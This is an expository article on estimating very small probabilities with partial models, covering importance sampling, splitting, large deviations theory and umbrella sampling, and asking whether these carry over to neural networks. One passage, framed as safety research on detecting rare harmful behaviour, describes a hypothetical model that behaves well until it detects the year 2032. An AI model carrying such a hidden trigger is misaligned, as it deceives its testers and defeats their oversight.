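# Estimating rare events from partial models in physics and engineering, and whether neural networks allow the same

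## What it means to estimate a rare event from a partial model

Physicists and engineers often need the probability of something that hardly ever happens, such as a crystal starting to form in a supercooled liquid at a given moment, or a storm destroying a well-built bridge. In this field, a rare event is an outcome whose probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Specialists usually estimate such probabilities with a partial model, which describes a few quantities of a system and leaves out the rest. More recently, researchers have applied some of the same tools to neural networks, the trained programs behind present-day AI, because a network that behaves well on average can still do something very harmful on a tiny share of its inputs. In both settings, it is hard to know how much of the system someone must understand before they can trust the estimate.

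### Why ordinary sampling runs out

The straightforward way to estimate a probability is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing N random cases, running the system on each, and reporting the fraction in which the event occurs. If the true probability is p, the event occurs in about Np cases. That count typically varies by about √(Np), so the relative error is about 1/√(Np). To estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ to within 10%, Np has to be about 100, so N has to be about 10¹¹.

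That formula does not depend on how complicated the system is. Monte Carlo sampling requires no insight into the system, only the ability to draw cases and recognise the event, and there is little reason to use anything else when people can draw enough samples. As events get rarer, the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran small language models (programs that predict the next fragment of a text) on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, to get reference values for outputs as rare as one in a billion. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, later calculated that the reference values for the rarest outputs rest on about four hits each, which leaves a relative standard error of about 48%.

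If we take far fewer than 1/p draws, we usually get zero hits, which doesn't let us distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. For many systems of n random parts, the probability of a given deviation from the average shrinks exponentially as n grows, at a rate given by a "rate function". The number of draws needed therefore grows exponentially too, as Touchette points out in *A basic introduction to large deviations* (2011).

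### Two identities

Most ways round this cost use one of two identities. Importance sampling means drawing from a different distribution in which the event is common, then weighting each draw to correct for the change. Let p(x) be the probability that the system's own randomness produces the case x. Let q(x) be the probability of x under the substitute, which specialists call the proposal distribution. Let h(x) equal 1 if the event occurs in case x and 0 if it does not. Then, with the sums running over all cases,

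P(event) = Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · (p(x)/q(x)) · h(x)

The right-hand sum is the left-hand sum with each term multiplied and divided by q(x). The probability of the event is therefore the average, over draws from q, of a quantity that equals the weight p/q when the event occurs and zero when it doesn't. This is exact for any q that gives nonzero probability to every case in which the event can occur.

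The chance that thirty fair coins all land heads is 2⁻³⁰, about 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Estimating it to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 10¹¹ rounds of tosses. If the coins are instead biased to land heads nine times in ten, all thirty land heads in about 4.2% of rounds. Weighting each of those rounds by (0.5/0.9)³⁰, about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, corrects for the bias and gives 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ again, but takes only about 2,300 rounds for the same accuracy.

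The best possible proposal distribution is the original distribution restricted to the cases where the event occurs. It gives an estimate with no random error. But as Touchette notes, its formula contains the probability we want to estimate, so in practice people look for a distribution close to it.

Splitting writes the small probability as a product of larger conditional ones and estimates them in turn; structural engineers call it subset simulation. It needs a score s, a number saying how close a state is to the event. Choose thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ so that the event amounts to a score of at least Lₖ. Then

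P(s ≥ Lₖ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁)

where the bar means "given that". Parulekar and Liu describe a common way to run it. Start with a population of random states and set a threshold that some fraction of them passes. Discard the states below it, copy the survivors until the population is back to its old size, and move the copies about at random without letting them fall under the threshold. Then set the next threshold and repeat. A probability of 10⁻⁹ becomes nine factors of one in ten. If the draws at each level were independent, about 8,100 per level, or 73,000 in all, would give 10% accuracy. Copies start out identical and take time to drift apart, so the real cost is higher, though still nowhere near 10¹¹.

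Neither identity explains why the system produces the event. Any understanding the analyst has of this goes into the choice of q or s.

### A partial model as the answer, and as the guide

An analyst can put a partial model to two quite different uses here.

One way to use a partial model is to fit it and read the rare probability off it. Any error in the model's tail then carries over into the estimate. Suppose the event is a value at least six standard deviations above the mean. Its probability is about 10⁻⁹ if the quantity follows a Gaussian distribution, but about 10⁻⁴ if it follows a Laplace distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, whose exponential tails shrink more slowly. An analyst who has measured only the mean and standard deviation, however precisely, could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred thousand.

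The other use of a partial model is to guide the sampling. The partial model supplies the proposal distribution or the score, and the full system is used to check whether the event occurred on each draw. The weights correct for a poor guide, so using one only increases the number of draws needed. For example, coins that land heads seven times in ten are a worse guide to thirty heads than the coins above. They give the same answer, but need about 4.4 million rounds instead of 2,300.

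The guarantee holds only if the guide does not miss any part of the event. If the event is instead "thirty heads or thirty tails", coins that favour heads nine times in ten will show thirty tails once in 10³⁰ rounds. No feasible run will contain that outcome, so the estimate will settle at half the true value. The formal condition on q still holds, because thirty tails is possible under q. Repeated runs will agree with one another, and nothing in the output will show the error.

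In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the neural-network version of the problem, Hilton likewise warns that a proposal distribution concentrated on a very small part of the event gives enormous weights to the rest. The samples can also miss the event altogether. Parulekar and Liu found that, for the rarest outputs, importance sampling over input text often found no trigger (an input on which the network behaves in the rare way) and so gave an estimate of zero.

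A single calculation can mix the two uses, and its result is then only as reliable as the weaker one. Parulekar and Liu fit a smooth distribution to a network's activations, the numbers the network computes at its internal layers for a given input, and then run splitting on that distribution. Splitting is sound in principle, but here it finds the tail of the fitted distribution, which may differ from the tail of the real activations. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that any mismatch carries over into the result.

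Wu and Hilton compared using a partial model as a guide to sampling with using it as the answer. On the same small language models, importance sampling did better than extrapolating from a distribution fitted to internal values. But they also give a case where a simple partial model provides an answer and every known guide fails. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a particular chosen output, so a search for hits is hopeless, but treating the outputs as random gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶. This estimate has to be taken largely on trust, because sampling could not confirm a probability near 10⁻⁷⁷.

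### Three meanings of "without understanding"

The claim that physicists and engineers estimate these probabilities without understanding their systems can mean at least three things, and these support different conclusions.

A model may be partial because nobody knows the microscopic law, the complete rule that fixes how the system's smallest parts behave. For example, a hydrologist with a century of flood heights but no usable equations for the river has to extrapolate from the record. The hydrologist can't use importance sampling, because that requires a model to run on inputs drawn from an altered distribution.

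A model may be partial because somebody knows the law that governs a system but not why the system behaves as it does. A chemist who simulates water writes the forces between the molecules into the program, but may have no idea which arrangement of molecules starts a crystal. Trained neural networks can be partly understood in the same way. A network is a long calculation, and its owner can look up every weight (the coefficients that training has adjusted) and compute any output. *Returning to ARC* (2026), an essay by the executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, gives an example. Anyone can measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 succeeds on a batch of random mathematics problems, but nobody can derive that rate by analysing how the model works. Networks are easier in one respect, because the weights specify the network exactly, whereas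 a simulated force law only approximates real water.

Or it may mean that no person understands the system, although a machine has a description good enough to calculate with, possibly even a complete one that people can't read.

Guided sampling has succeeded mostly where people know the law a system follows but not why it produces the rare event. The exact correction depends on that law, because it requires computing p/q for each draw and running the full system to see whether the event occurred. A chemist may understand the system only partly, as long as the computer has full access to it. These successes therefore provide little evidence about systems whose law is unknown, and they do not prove that ignorance is harmless in general.

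### The network problem and the argument by analogy

Wu and Hilton define the problem for neural networks in terms of a model M, a specified input distribution D, and an event C that equals 1 for unwanted outputs and 0 for all others. The task is to estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D, where that probability is too small for random sampling to find any cases. In their tests, the event was that one particular token, a word or fragment of a word, was the model's top choice. The definition also allows much more elaborate events, such as the model writing buggy code, if a second model reads the code and classifies it as buggy or not. It matters little whether M itself behaves randomly because, as Hilton remarks, the random bits can be counted as part of the input.

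Wu and Hilton give two reasons to study behaviour too rare to show up in testing. A system in use may meet far more inputs than it met in training, and a change in the inputs, whether accidental or made by an attacker, can make a rare trigger common. Hilton imagines a model that checks on every input whether the year is 2032 yet and behaves well until it is. To see the bad behaviour, a tester has to forge documents convincing enough to pass the check. With a good estimator, the tester could instead randomise the details that are hard to forge, so that some combination in the distribution is convincing, and detect the danger without finding that combination. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a crude estimate might be enough to distinguish a system that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe from one that could only cause it by accident,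 because the first would do so far more often.

Set beside the physicist's problem, this one invites an argument by analogy:

1. Physicists and engineers have obtained trustworthy estimates of very small probabilities while understanding only part of why their systems behave as they do.
2. Partial understanding was enough because of certain features of the systems and the methods: a graded measure of closeness to the event, a dominant way of failing, parts that average out, an exact correction for a wrong guide, and inputs that follow a known law and are indifferent to the outcome.
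3. Trained neural networks share those features.

If all three premises hold, partial understanding should be enough for the tail probabilities of networks as well.

The argument is easier to outline than to find in print. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) probably come closest to making it, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They are physicists who apply rare-event methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, including the sample weights, to a small language model trained on children's stories. They hold that the mathematics applies at any model size, and that the basic method needs only the text the model produces, not its internal weights. They claim that the methods carry over, but not that people can therefore make do with less understanding of language models, so they are not committed to premise 3 in its full strength.

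Premise 1 is a historical claim, and it is most plausible for people who have the law but lack the reasons. Premise 2 is harder to assess than it looks, because different methods rely on different features. Rate functions are most useful where many parts average out. Umbrella sampling, the standard technique in chemistry, relies on exact reweighting. The "design point" used in engineering, which is the most likely combination of inputs at which failure occurs, is informative when one way of failing dominates. Even if a network lacks one of these features, a method that relies on another could still work.

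Most of the doubt concerns premise 3. Knowing the law completely does not guarantee a graded score. For the hash function, no known measure ranks wrong inputs by how close they are to the chosen output. Whether trained networks contain anything similar is an empirical question. Even if the analogy fails, its conclusion could still be true, because networks may allow estimates for reasons that have no counterpart in physics.

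### A rival view: full understanding that no one need read

The argument by analogy accepts an incomplete understanding, whereas the Alignment Research Center (ARC) seeks a complete one that people need not be able to follow. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets as its goal a "full, algorithmic understanding" of a network, which it contrasts with the partial, human understanding that most research on the insides of networks seeks. ARC uses "explanation" to mean a formal object from which an algorithm computes an estimate, and which may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person. Hilton, who works at ARC, concedes that "explanation" may be a poor word for something nobody necessarily understands.

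*Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Somebody who knows they are independent can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, getting 10⁻¹⁸ after roughly three million draws, where direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸. Three million draws give only about one hit per condition, so by the 1/√(Np) rule, 10% accuracy would take several hundred million draws, still far fewer than the 10²⁰ that direct sampling would need. However, the estimate is only right if the conditions really are independent. If they always occurred together, the real probability would be one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 10¹².

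This explains much of why ARC requires so much of an explanation. ARC takes its estimate from the explanation itself and does not use the network's weights to correct mistakes. The explanation therefore has to be right about the tail, including any hidden link between conditions that looks unimportant on ordinary inputs, whereas a guide can be roughly right. In return, ARC's method does not have to find a trigger, which is where guides fail.

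ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. Because the explanation could simply include the average, ARC requires it to work for a randomly chosen question about the network. The algorithm must also work by deduction. Suppose it has only a rough argument that the average output is 0, and then checks a hundred inputs and gets 1 each time. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1, but ARC's algorithm should give 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because it has no argument that the other inputs behave like the hundred it checked.

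ARC also appeals to physics, but draws nearly the opposite lesson, that understanding is attainable. *Returning to ARC* observes that when a computational experiment gives a surprising result, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, people have eventually explained it in essentially every case. The essay infers that explanations of networks also exist, since networks differ from other computations only in being more complex. This argument doesn't address how well one can do without understanding.

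*Returning to ARC* puts the chance that the search for explanations is tractable at "less than 50-50". The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has estimators that beat sampling, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed for wide networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Training adds structure that the explanation has to capture, and this can be difficult even in small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Of the three that ARC has studied in detail, it fully understands the smallest but not the largest.

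## Large deviations: when a few numbers fix the tail

The argument by analogy relies partly on systems whose many parts average out. Large deviations theory is the mathematics of rare events in such systems. Its theorems have explicit conditions, so we can check what an analyst has to know before trusting the answer.

### The large deviation principle

Let Aₙ be some quantity in a system of size n, such as the fraction of its n parts that have failed. Aₙ obeys a large deviation principle if, for large n,

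P(Aₙ is close to a) ≈ exp(−n I(a))

where I is the rate function. The approximation concerns logarithms: −(1/n) ln P tends to I(a) as n grows. Factors that change more slowly than exponentially in n, such as √n, vanish in this limit. I(a) is zero at the value where Aₙ settles in a very large system, and positive at values that become exponentially unlikely.

*The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (Touchette, 2009) starts with n fair coin tosses. The fraction r of heads has the rate function ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). This is zero at r = ½. At r = 1 it equals ln 2, which gives the correct probability of all heads, 2⁻ⁿ.

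Most events cover a range of values, such as "at least 3% of the parts fail". The probability is then a sum of many exponentials. For large n the largest term dominates the sum, so only the smallest value of I in the range matters.

The size n can be something other than a number of parts. In an example from *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025), weak noise occasionally pushes a particle over an energy barrier, and the reciprocal of the noise strength takes the place of n.

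### Cramér's theorem

The first theorem of this kind came from insurance. In *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, English translation 2018), Harald Cramér studied sums of a large number n of independent terms, such as the claims on an insurer. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is roughly normal, but this approximation is reliable only for deviations from the mean of order √n. Cramér wanted the probability of deviations proportional to n.

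Half of the result can be proved in three steps. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent with the same distribution, let Aₙ be their average, and let a be larger than the mean of that distribution. Let E denote the mean of a random quantity, and let k be any positive number.

First, Aₙ ≥ a happens exactly when exp(k(X₁ + … + Xₙ)) ≥ exp(nka). Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Hence

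P(Aₙ ≥ a) ≤ E[exp(k(X₁ + … + Xₙ))] / exp(nka)

Second, the terms are independent, so the mean of the product of the factors exp(kXᵢ) is the product of their means. Writing λ(k) = ln E[exp(kX)] for a single term, we get

P(Aₙ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−n(ka − λ(k)))

Third, this is true for every positive k, so the analyst can pick the k that makes the bound smallest:

P(Aₙ ≥ a) ≤ exp(−n I(a)), where I(a) = max over k of [ka − λ(k)]

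The bound holds for every n, large or small. To show that the probability is not exponentially smaller than this, Cramér used tilting, which means reweighting a distribution by an exponential of a chosen quantity so that its rare values become typical. Here the weight is exp(kx), with k chosen so that a becomes the new mean. Averages near a are then common, and each outcome's original probability differs from its tilted one by a known factor, which is close to exp(−nI(a)) for those averages. (The same trick gives a sampling method.)

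All of this requires E[exp(kX)], the exponential moment, to be finite for some range of k around zero.

### A thousand parts

Suppose 1,000 independent parts each fail with probability 0.01. The number of failures has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.15. Adding up the binomial probabilities gives the exact probability of at least 30 failures, 2.06 × 10⁻⁷.

To apply Cramér's theorem, let X be 1 if a part fails and 0 otherwise. Then E[exp(kX)] = 0.99 + 0.01eᵏ. The best k for a = 0.03 satisfies eᵏ = (0.03 × 0.99)/(0.97 × 0.01) ≈ 3.06, and substituting it gives

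I(0.03) = 0.03 ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.01316

So the exponential estimate is exp(−13.16), or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. A normal curve with the right mean and variance gives 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. (Starting the curve at 29.5, the usual correction for whole numbers, raises this only to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰.) The same calculation for smaller and larger systems gives:

| Parts | Failures | Exact probability | Normal curve | exp(−nI) |
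|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | at least 3 | 0.079 | 0.022 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | at least 30 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | at least 300 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵⁸ |

For 1,000 parts, the normal curve gives a tail probability that is too low by a factor of about 2,000. It effectively replaces the rate function with the parabola that fits it best near the mean. At a = 0.03 the parabola gives an exponent of 20.2 instead of the true 13.2, and that difference alone accounts for a factor of about 1,100. The parabola is symmetric about the mean, but the count of failures is lopsided because it cannot fall below zero and can rise far above ten.

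The problem can be solved by knowing that each part either fails or doesn't, because the single number 0.01 then determines every exponential moment. Measuring a few more moments does not solve it. Adding the skewness changes the exponent from 20.2 to 6.9, which overshoots badly. The next correction brings it back to 20.2, and the one after that takes it to 4.2. The series diverges because the rate function has a singularity at zero, which is closer to the mean than 0.03 is.

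The exponential estimate errs in the other direction, by a factor of about nine, because it leaves out the prefactor, the part of the probability that varies slowly with n. In the tilted system each part fails 3% of the time, so 30 failures are typical, but the chance of exactly 30 is only about 0.074. Each failure beyond 30 divides an outcome's weight by 3.06. Together these effects give a prefactor of about 0.11 and a corrected estimate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, within 3% of the exact answer. The general formula, due to Bahadur and Rao, appears in *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities* (2012). Cramér found a prefactor proportional to 1/√n before them, but under a smoothness condition that doesn't hold when each part either fails or works.

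As the system grows, the uncorrected exponential estimate is too high by a larger factor (about 3, 9 and 29 in the three rows of the table), but the error in its exponent falls from 48% to 15% to 2.5%. Small systems may be too far from the limit. For 100 parts, the estimate is 0.27 when the probability is 0.079, which is not much use. Touchette plots −(1/n) ln P for small n and similarly finds curves that differ visibly from the rate function but approach it as n grows.

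### Dependent parts and coarse descriptions

If the parts influence one another, the second step of the derivation fails, because the mean of a product is no longer the product of the means. The Gärtner–Ellis theorem gets round this by defining λ for the whole system:

λ(k) = limit of (1/n) ln E[exp(nkAₙ)] as n grows

If this limit exists and is differentiable (its graph has no corners), Aₙ obeys a large deviation principle with the same formula for I as before. Aₙ doesn't have to be an average, and any kind of dependence is allowed, because it affects the result only through λ. As Burenev and colleagues point out, the difficulty of finding a rate function then becomes that of finding λ.

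That difficulty is real, because measuring parts one at a time doesn't reveal how they depend on each other. Take a chain of bits in which the first is a fair coin toss and each later bit copies its predecessor with probability ¾ and flips it otherwise. Any single bit is 1 half the time, as with independent tosses. But a run of 100 ones has probability ½ × 0.75⁹⁹, or about 2 × 10⁻¹³, against 8 × 10⁻³¹ for independent bits. Someone who measured only the individual bits and assumed independence would therefore underestimate the probability by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Knowing the copying rule makes the dependence easy to handle, since λ(k) is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of a two-by-two matrix.

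Another result, the contraction principle, explains when it is legitimate to drop detail. Suppose a detailed description A has rate function I_A, and the analyst only cares about a coarser quantity B = h(A), where h is continuous. Then

I_B(b) = the smallest I_A(a) among all a with h(a) = b

The coarse event happens through the most likely of the detailed states that produce it, which specialists call a dominating point.

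For example, suppose 100 throws of a fair die average 4.5 instead of 3.5. The detailed description is the share of throws landing on each face, and its rate function is the sum of lⱼ ln(lⱼ/ρⱼ), where lⱼ is the observed share of face j and ρⱼ its probability, here 1/6. One way to average 4.5 is to throw only fours and fives, in equal numbers. The rate function then equals ln 3 ≈ 1.10 per throw, which gives a probability of roughly e^(−110). The smallest value for any set of shares averaging 4.5 is 0.178 per throw, which gives roughly e^(−18). It occurs at the tilted distribution, where the shares rise by a constant factor of about 1.45 from each face to the next, from 5% ones to 35% sixes. All other ways of reaching 4.5 are negligible on the exponential scale.

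This is a strong justification for partial models, because a coarse quantity has its own rate function, which we can use without following the details. But deriving that function by contraction means minimising over the detailed description, so we need that description first. Computing λ directly for the coarse quantity requires the same information in another form.

### Entropy as a rate function

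Statistical mechanics explains how matter behaves in bulk from the behaviour of its particles. Touchette argues that large deviations theory is the mathematics of statistical mechanics, much as differential geometry is the mathematics of general relativity.

The central correspondence is short enough to derive. Take n particles, each with q possible states, and treat all qⁿ arrangements as equally likely. Suppose the number of arrangements with energy u per particle grows like exp(n s(u)). Physicists call s the entropy per particle. The probability of u is that number divided by qⁿ, so

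I(u) = ln q − s(u)

Entropy is therefore a rate function with the sign reversed and a constant added. The most probable energy is the one with the highest entropy, and departures from it are exponentially unlikely. If the particles are spins that point up or down independently, the exponent for at least 55% pointing up is about 0.005 per spin. For 1,000 spins, the probability is roughly exp(−5), ignoring any prefactor. For 10²⁰ spins, it is about exp(−5 × 10¹⁷), which is why a visible lump of matter has definite properties even though its particles move at random.

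The free energy, which physicists use to calculate equilibrium at a fixed temperature, is λ up to a sign and a constant. The formula I(a) = max[ka − λ(k)] then becomes the thermodynamic relation between free energy and entropy. The rule that an isolated system maximises its entropy follows from the contraction principle.

This seems right as a claim about the mathematics of equilibrium, because the correspondences are derivations and not just resemblances. The physics is still necessary, since the assumption that arrangements are equally likely and the formula for the energy both come from it.

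How many numbers are needed also depends on the interactions. In mean-field models, where every particle interacts equally with every other, the energy depends on a few averages, and the rate functions of those averages are enough. The Ising model is a grid of spins in which each interacts only with its neighbours. Touchette notes that for short-range models like this, the only general summary that determines the energy is the empirical process, which records the frequencies of local patterns of every size and so takes far more than a few numbers to describe.

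### When one term does all the work

A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values are much more common than under an exponential law. Its exponential moments are then infinite for every k > 0, so Cramér's bound is useless.

Heavy tails also change how the event happens. In the 1,000-part example, 30 failures come from many parts each contributing a little. With heavy tails, a large sum usually comes from one enormous term, while the rest are ordinary. For a broad class of such distributions, Denisov, Dieker and Shneer proved that, as t grows, the chance that a sum of N terms exceeds t approaches N times the chance that a single term does. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (2026) recounts this result, which specialists call the principle of a single big jump.

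Suppose an insurer has 1,000 independent losses, each of which exceeds x with probability x⁻³ for x above 1. Their total has mean 1,500 and standard deviation about 27. Under a normal approximation, the chance of a total above 2,000 is around 10⁻⁷⁴. The single-jump estimate of the same chance is 1,000 × 500⁻³, or 8 × 10⁻⁶.

Ordinary data would not reveal this. The variance is finite, so the central limit theorem applies and most totals look normal. The two estimates cross only about three standard deviations above the mean. *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables* (2023) works out where sums of this kind change from collective behaviour to the single big jump. Touchette gives a similar example, with finite variance and a rate function that is zero everywhere. Even finite moments of every order do not guarantee a finite exponential moment. A distribution whose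 tail shrinks like exp(−√x) has all of those moments, but its exponential moment is infinite for every k > 0.

A few numbers can still determine the probability here, but they are different from the earlier ones. They are the number of terms and the shape of one term's tail, and the bulk of the data gives little information about the tail's shape. The same issue arises if a neural network's activations have heavy tails. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) notes that, in real systems, a finite propagation speed cuts off the far tail of spreading processes, and correlations may require a new version of the principle.

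### Shared causes and phase transitions

Suppose that on one day in 10,000, a cold spell raises the failure probability of each of the 1,000 parts in the earlier example from 0.01 to 0.05. Then 30 or more failures are almost certain that day. The probability of 30 or more failures on a random day is therefore about 10⁻⁴, some 500 times the probability for independent parts. Yet the average failure rate rises only from 0.01 to 0.010004, the variance of the count rises by less than 2%, and the correlation between any two parts is about 0.000016.

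The rate function now has two zeros, at 0.01 and 0.05, with a hump between them. It is therefore not convex, and λ has a corner, so the Gärtner–Ellis theorem no longer applies. Burenev and colleagues give an example in which the theorem's formula gives the wrong rate. They average n standard Gaussian terms, then add −1 or +1 according to a single coin toss. The formula gives a rate of zero everywhere between −1 and 1, but the true rate at 0 is ½, so the probability that the shifted average is near 0 is about exp(−n/2).

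That mistake is fairly harmless because it makes rare values look too common, but overlooking the cold spell altogether is dangerous. Touchette stresses that nonconvex rate functions are a problem for this theorem, not for large deviations theory as a whole. An analyst who knows about the cold spell can treat cold and ordinary days separately and combine the results.

Particles can produce something similar with no outside cause. Below a critical temperature, the spins of a two-dimensional Ising model mostly line up, either up or down. To get a magnetisation in between, a large island of opposite spins has to form. The extra energy this takes lies along the island's border, whose length grows like √n rather than n, the number of spins. Touchette reports that the probability therefore shrinks like exp(−b√n) for some constant b, while the usual rate function is zero across the whole range.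 An outcome with a rate of zero can thus still be very unlikely, since √n is 1,000 for a million spins. The zero rate here means that the analyst has used the wrong scale, and finding the right one takes some understanding of how the spins arrange themselves.

A rate function can also lose smoothness while remaining convex. In another of Touchette's examples, Y/n is added to the average of n standard Gaussian variables, where Y is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The added term vanishes as n grows. If s is the value of the resulting sum, the rate function is s²/2 up to s = 1, the same as without Y, but s − ½ beyond that point. With ten Gaussian variables, the chance that their total plus Y reaches 20 is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ without Y. Someone who fitted the rate function below s = 1 and extended the curve would have no warning of the change.

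Physicists have linked breaks of this sort to phase transitions, often by heuristic arguments. Zamparo (2018), in *Large Deviations in Renewal Theory and Renewal Models of Statistical Mechanics*, proves large deviation principles for exactly solvable models with phase transitions, including a model of DNA strands separating. The link can be studied rigorously in these models.

### How much knowledge was enough

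To estimate the exponent fully, the analyst needs the exponential moments of the parts and the way the parts depend on one another. If the parts are independent, the mean and maximum of each can be enough for a safe upper bound. Suppose each of 1,000 independent parts suffers damage between 0 and 1, with mean 0.01, and the analyst knows nothing else about the distribution. If X is the damage to one part, exp(kX) is at most 1 − X + Xeᵏ, because the exponential curve lies below the straight line joining its endpoints at X = 0 and X = 1. So E[exp(kX)] is at most 0.99 + 0.01eᵏ, and the bound from the 1,000-part example still holds: total damage reaches 30 with probability at most 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability could be far lower, even zero.

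This approach can also require little data. Inspecting 10,000 separate parts would turn up about 100 failures, enough to measure the failure probability to within about 10%. With an error of that size, the estimated probability of 30 failures could be anywhere from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. That range is wide, but observing the event directly would require about five million complete systems to expect even one occurrence.

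Nearly all of this saving comes from assuming independence, which the inspection does not test. Inspecting 10,000 parts would not reveal a correlation of 0.000016, yet in the cold-spell example a correlation that small changes the answer by a factor of 500. The analyst has to rule out a common cause some other way, usually by knowing how the system works.

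## Statistical mechanics: a rough guide with an exact correction

For most materials, nobody can calculate the function λ that the Gärtner–Ellis theorem requires. In a liquid, for example, the particles all interact, and no formula gives their joint exponential moments. But physicists and chemists usually have a microscopic law they can simulate, so they can sample the tail instead of deriving it.

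Let U(x) be the energy of state x, measured in units of the thermal energy, which sets the scale of random molecular motion at a given temperature. In equilibrium, the probability of x is proportional to exp(−U(x)). A computer can sample states in these proportions without knowing the constant of proportionality. In the Metropolis method, it repeatedly proposes a small random move and accepts it if the energy falls. If the energy rises by ΔU, it accepts the move with probability exp(−ΔU) and otherwise remains in the current state.

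*Enhanced Diffusion Sampling* (Xie, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate difficulties that rare states cause in simulations. The simulation moves in small steps, so it can stay in one region for longer than it is practical to run. Even independent samples would seldom land in an improbable state. For example, a moderately stable protein that needs 10 kilocalories per mole to unfold is unfolded in only about one equilibrium sample in 19 million.

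### Umbrella sampling

Torrie and Valleau proposed the standard remedy, umbrella sampling, in 1977. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score s(x). For a freezing liquid, this could be the number of particles in the largest crystalline cluster.
2. Pick a series of target scores. For each target j, add to the energy a penalty bⱼ(s) that grows as the score moves away from the target, and run a simulation with the energy U + bⱼ. Each such run is a "window".
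3. Place the targets close enough together that neighbouring windows visit some of the same scores.
4. Multiply the weight of each sampled state by exp(bⱼ), which cancels the penalty.
5. Use the overlaps to join the windows into one distribution.

The fifth step is necessary because cancelling the penalty gives only the relative probabilities of states within a window. Suppose clusters of 15 particles are a hundred times rarer than clusters of 10 in one window, and clusters of 20 are a hundred times rarer than clusters of 15 in the next. Then clusters of 20 are 10,000 times rarer than clusters of 10, though no single run had to measure a ratio that large. *A brief history of the introduction of generalized ensembles to Markov chain Monte Carlo simulations* (2016) describes a calculation in which ten joined windows reached states six to seven orders of magnitude too rare for an ordinary run.

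A single broad penalty could in principle cover the whole range, but it would have to nearly cancel the unknown variation in probability along the score. According to *Free energy differences*, Torrie and Valleau found the search for a suitable penalty "tedious" and suggested several overlapping runs instead.

### Joining the windows

The modern joining rule is the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), which Shirts and Chodera (2008) introduced in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*. An older method sorts the draws into bins, which adds an error that is hard to assess. MBAR uses the draws directly, and for large samples it has the lowest variance of any known estimator for data from multiple equilibrium states.

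*Reweighting from the mixture distribution* (Shirts, 2017) shows that if we pool the draws from all the windows and treat them as a sample from a single mixture distribution, MBAR is importance sampling with that mixture as the proposal distribution.

In symbols, let wⱼ(x) = exp(−bⱼ(s(x))), let Nⱼ be the number of draws in window j, and let Zⱼ be the mean of wⱼ under the original distribution. The density in window j is p(x)wⱼ(x)/Zⱼ. Dividing p(x) by the mixture density gives each pooled draw xₙ the weight

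Wₙ = 1 / Σⱼ (Nⱼ wⱼ(xₙ) / Zⱼ)

The probability of the event is the sum of Wₙ over the draws in which it occurs. The constants Zⱼ are unknown, but each is itself an average that the same weights can estimate:

Zⱼ = Σₙ Wₙ wⱼ(xₙ)

The computer guesses the Zⱼ, calculates the weights, updates the Zⱼ and repeats until the Zⱼ stop changing. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups of windows don't overlap, the draws contain almost no information about the ratio of their constants, and the joined estimate is unreliable.

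The weights no longer contain the original density p(x), so the correction needs only the penalties. Shirts and Chodera applied this to measurements of a DNA hairpin, a strand folded back on itself. Experimenters had held the hairpin between two glass beads and recorded its length under 16 constant pulling forces. Combining the recordings, without an energy function for the hairpin, gave error bars more than ten times smaller than those from one recording, in the range of lengths that this recording had covered poorly. The analyst therefore needs a system that can run under a known bias, which is a weaker requirement than being able to write down the system's law.

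The correction restores the distribution that the biased runs started from, even if that distribution is wrong. Xie and colleagues apply umbrella sampling to a neural network that generates protein structures. This cuts the time needed to estimate the stability of some proteins from about a year on one graphics processor to minutes or hours. But the reweighted estimate describes the network's distribution of structures, so if the network generates unfolded proteins too rarely, the estimate of how often they occur will also be too low.

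### Exponential tilting

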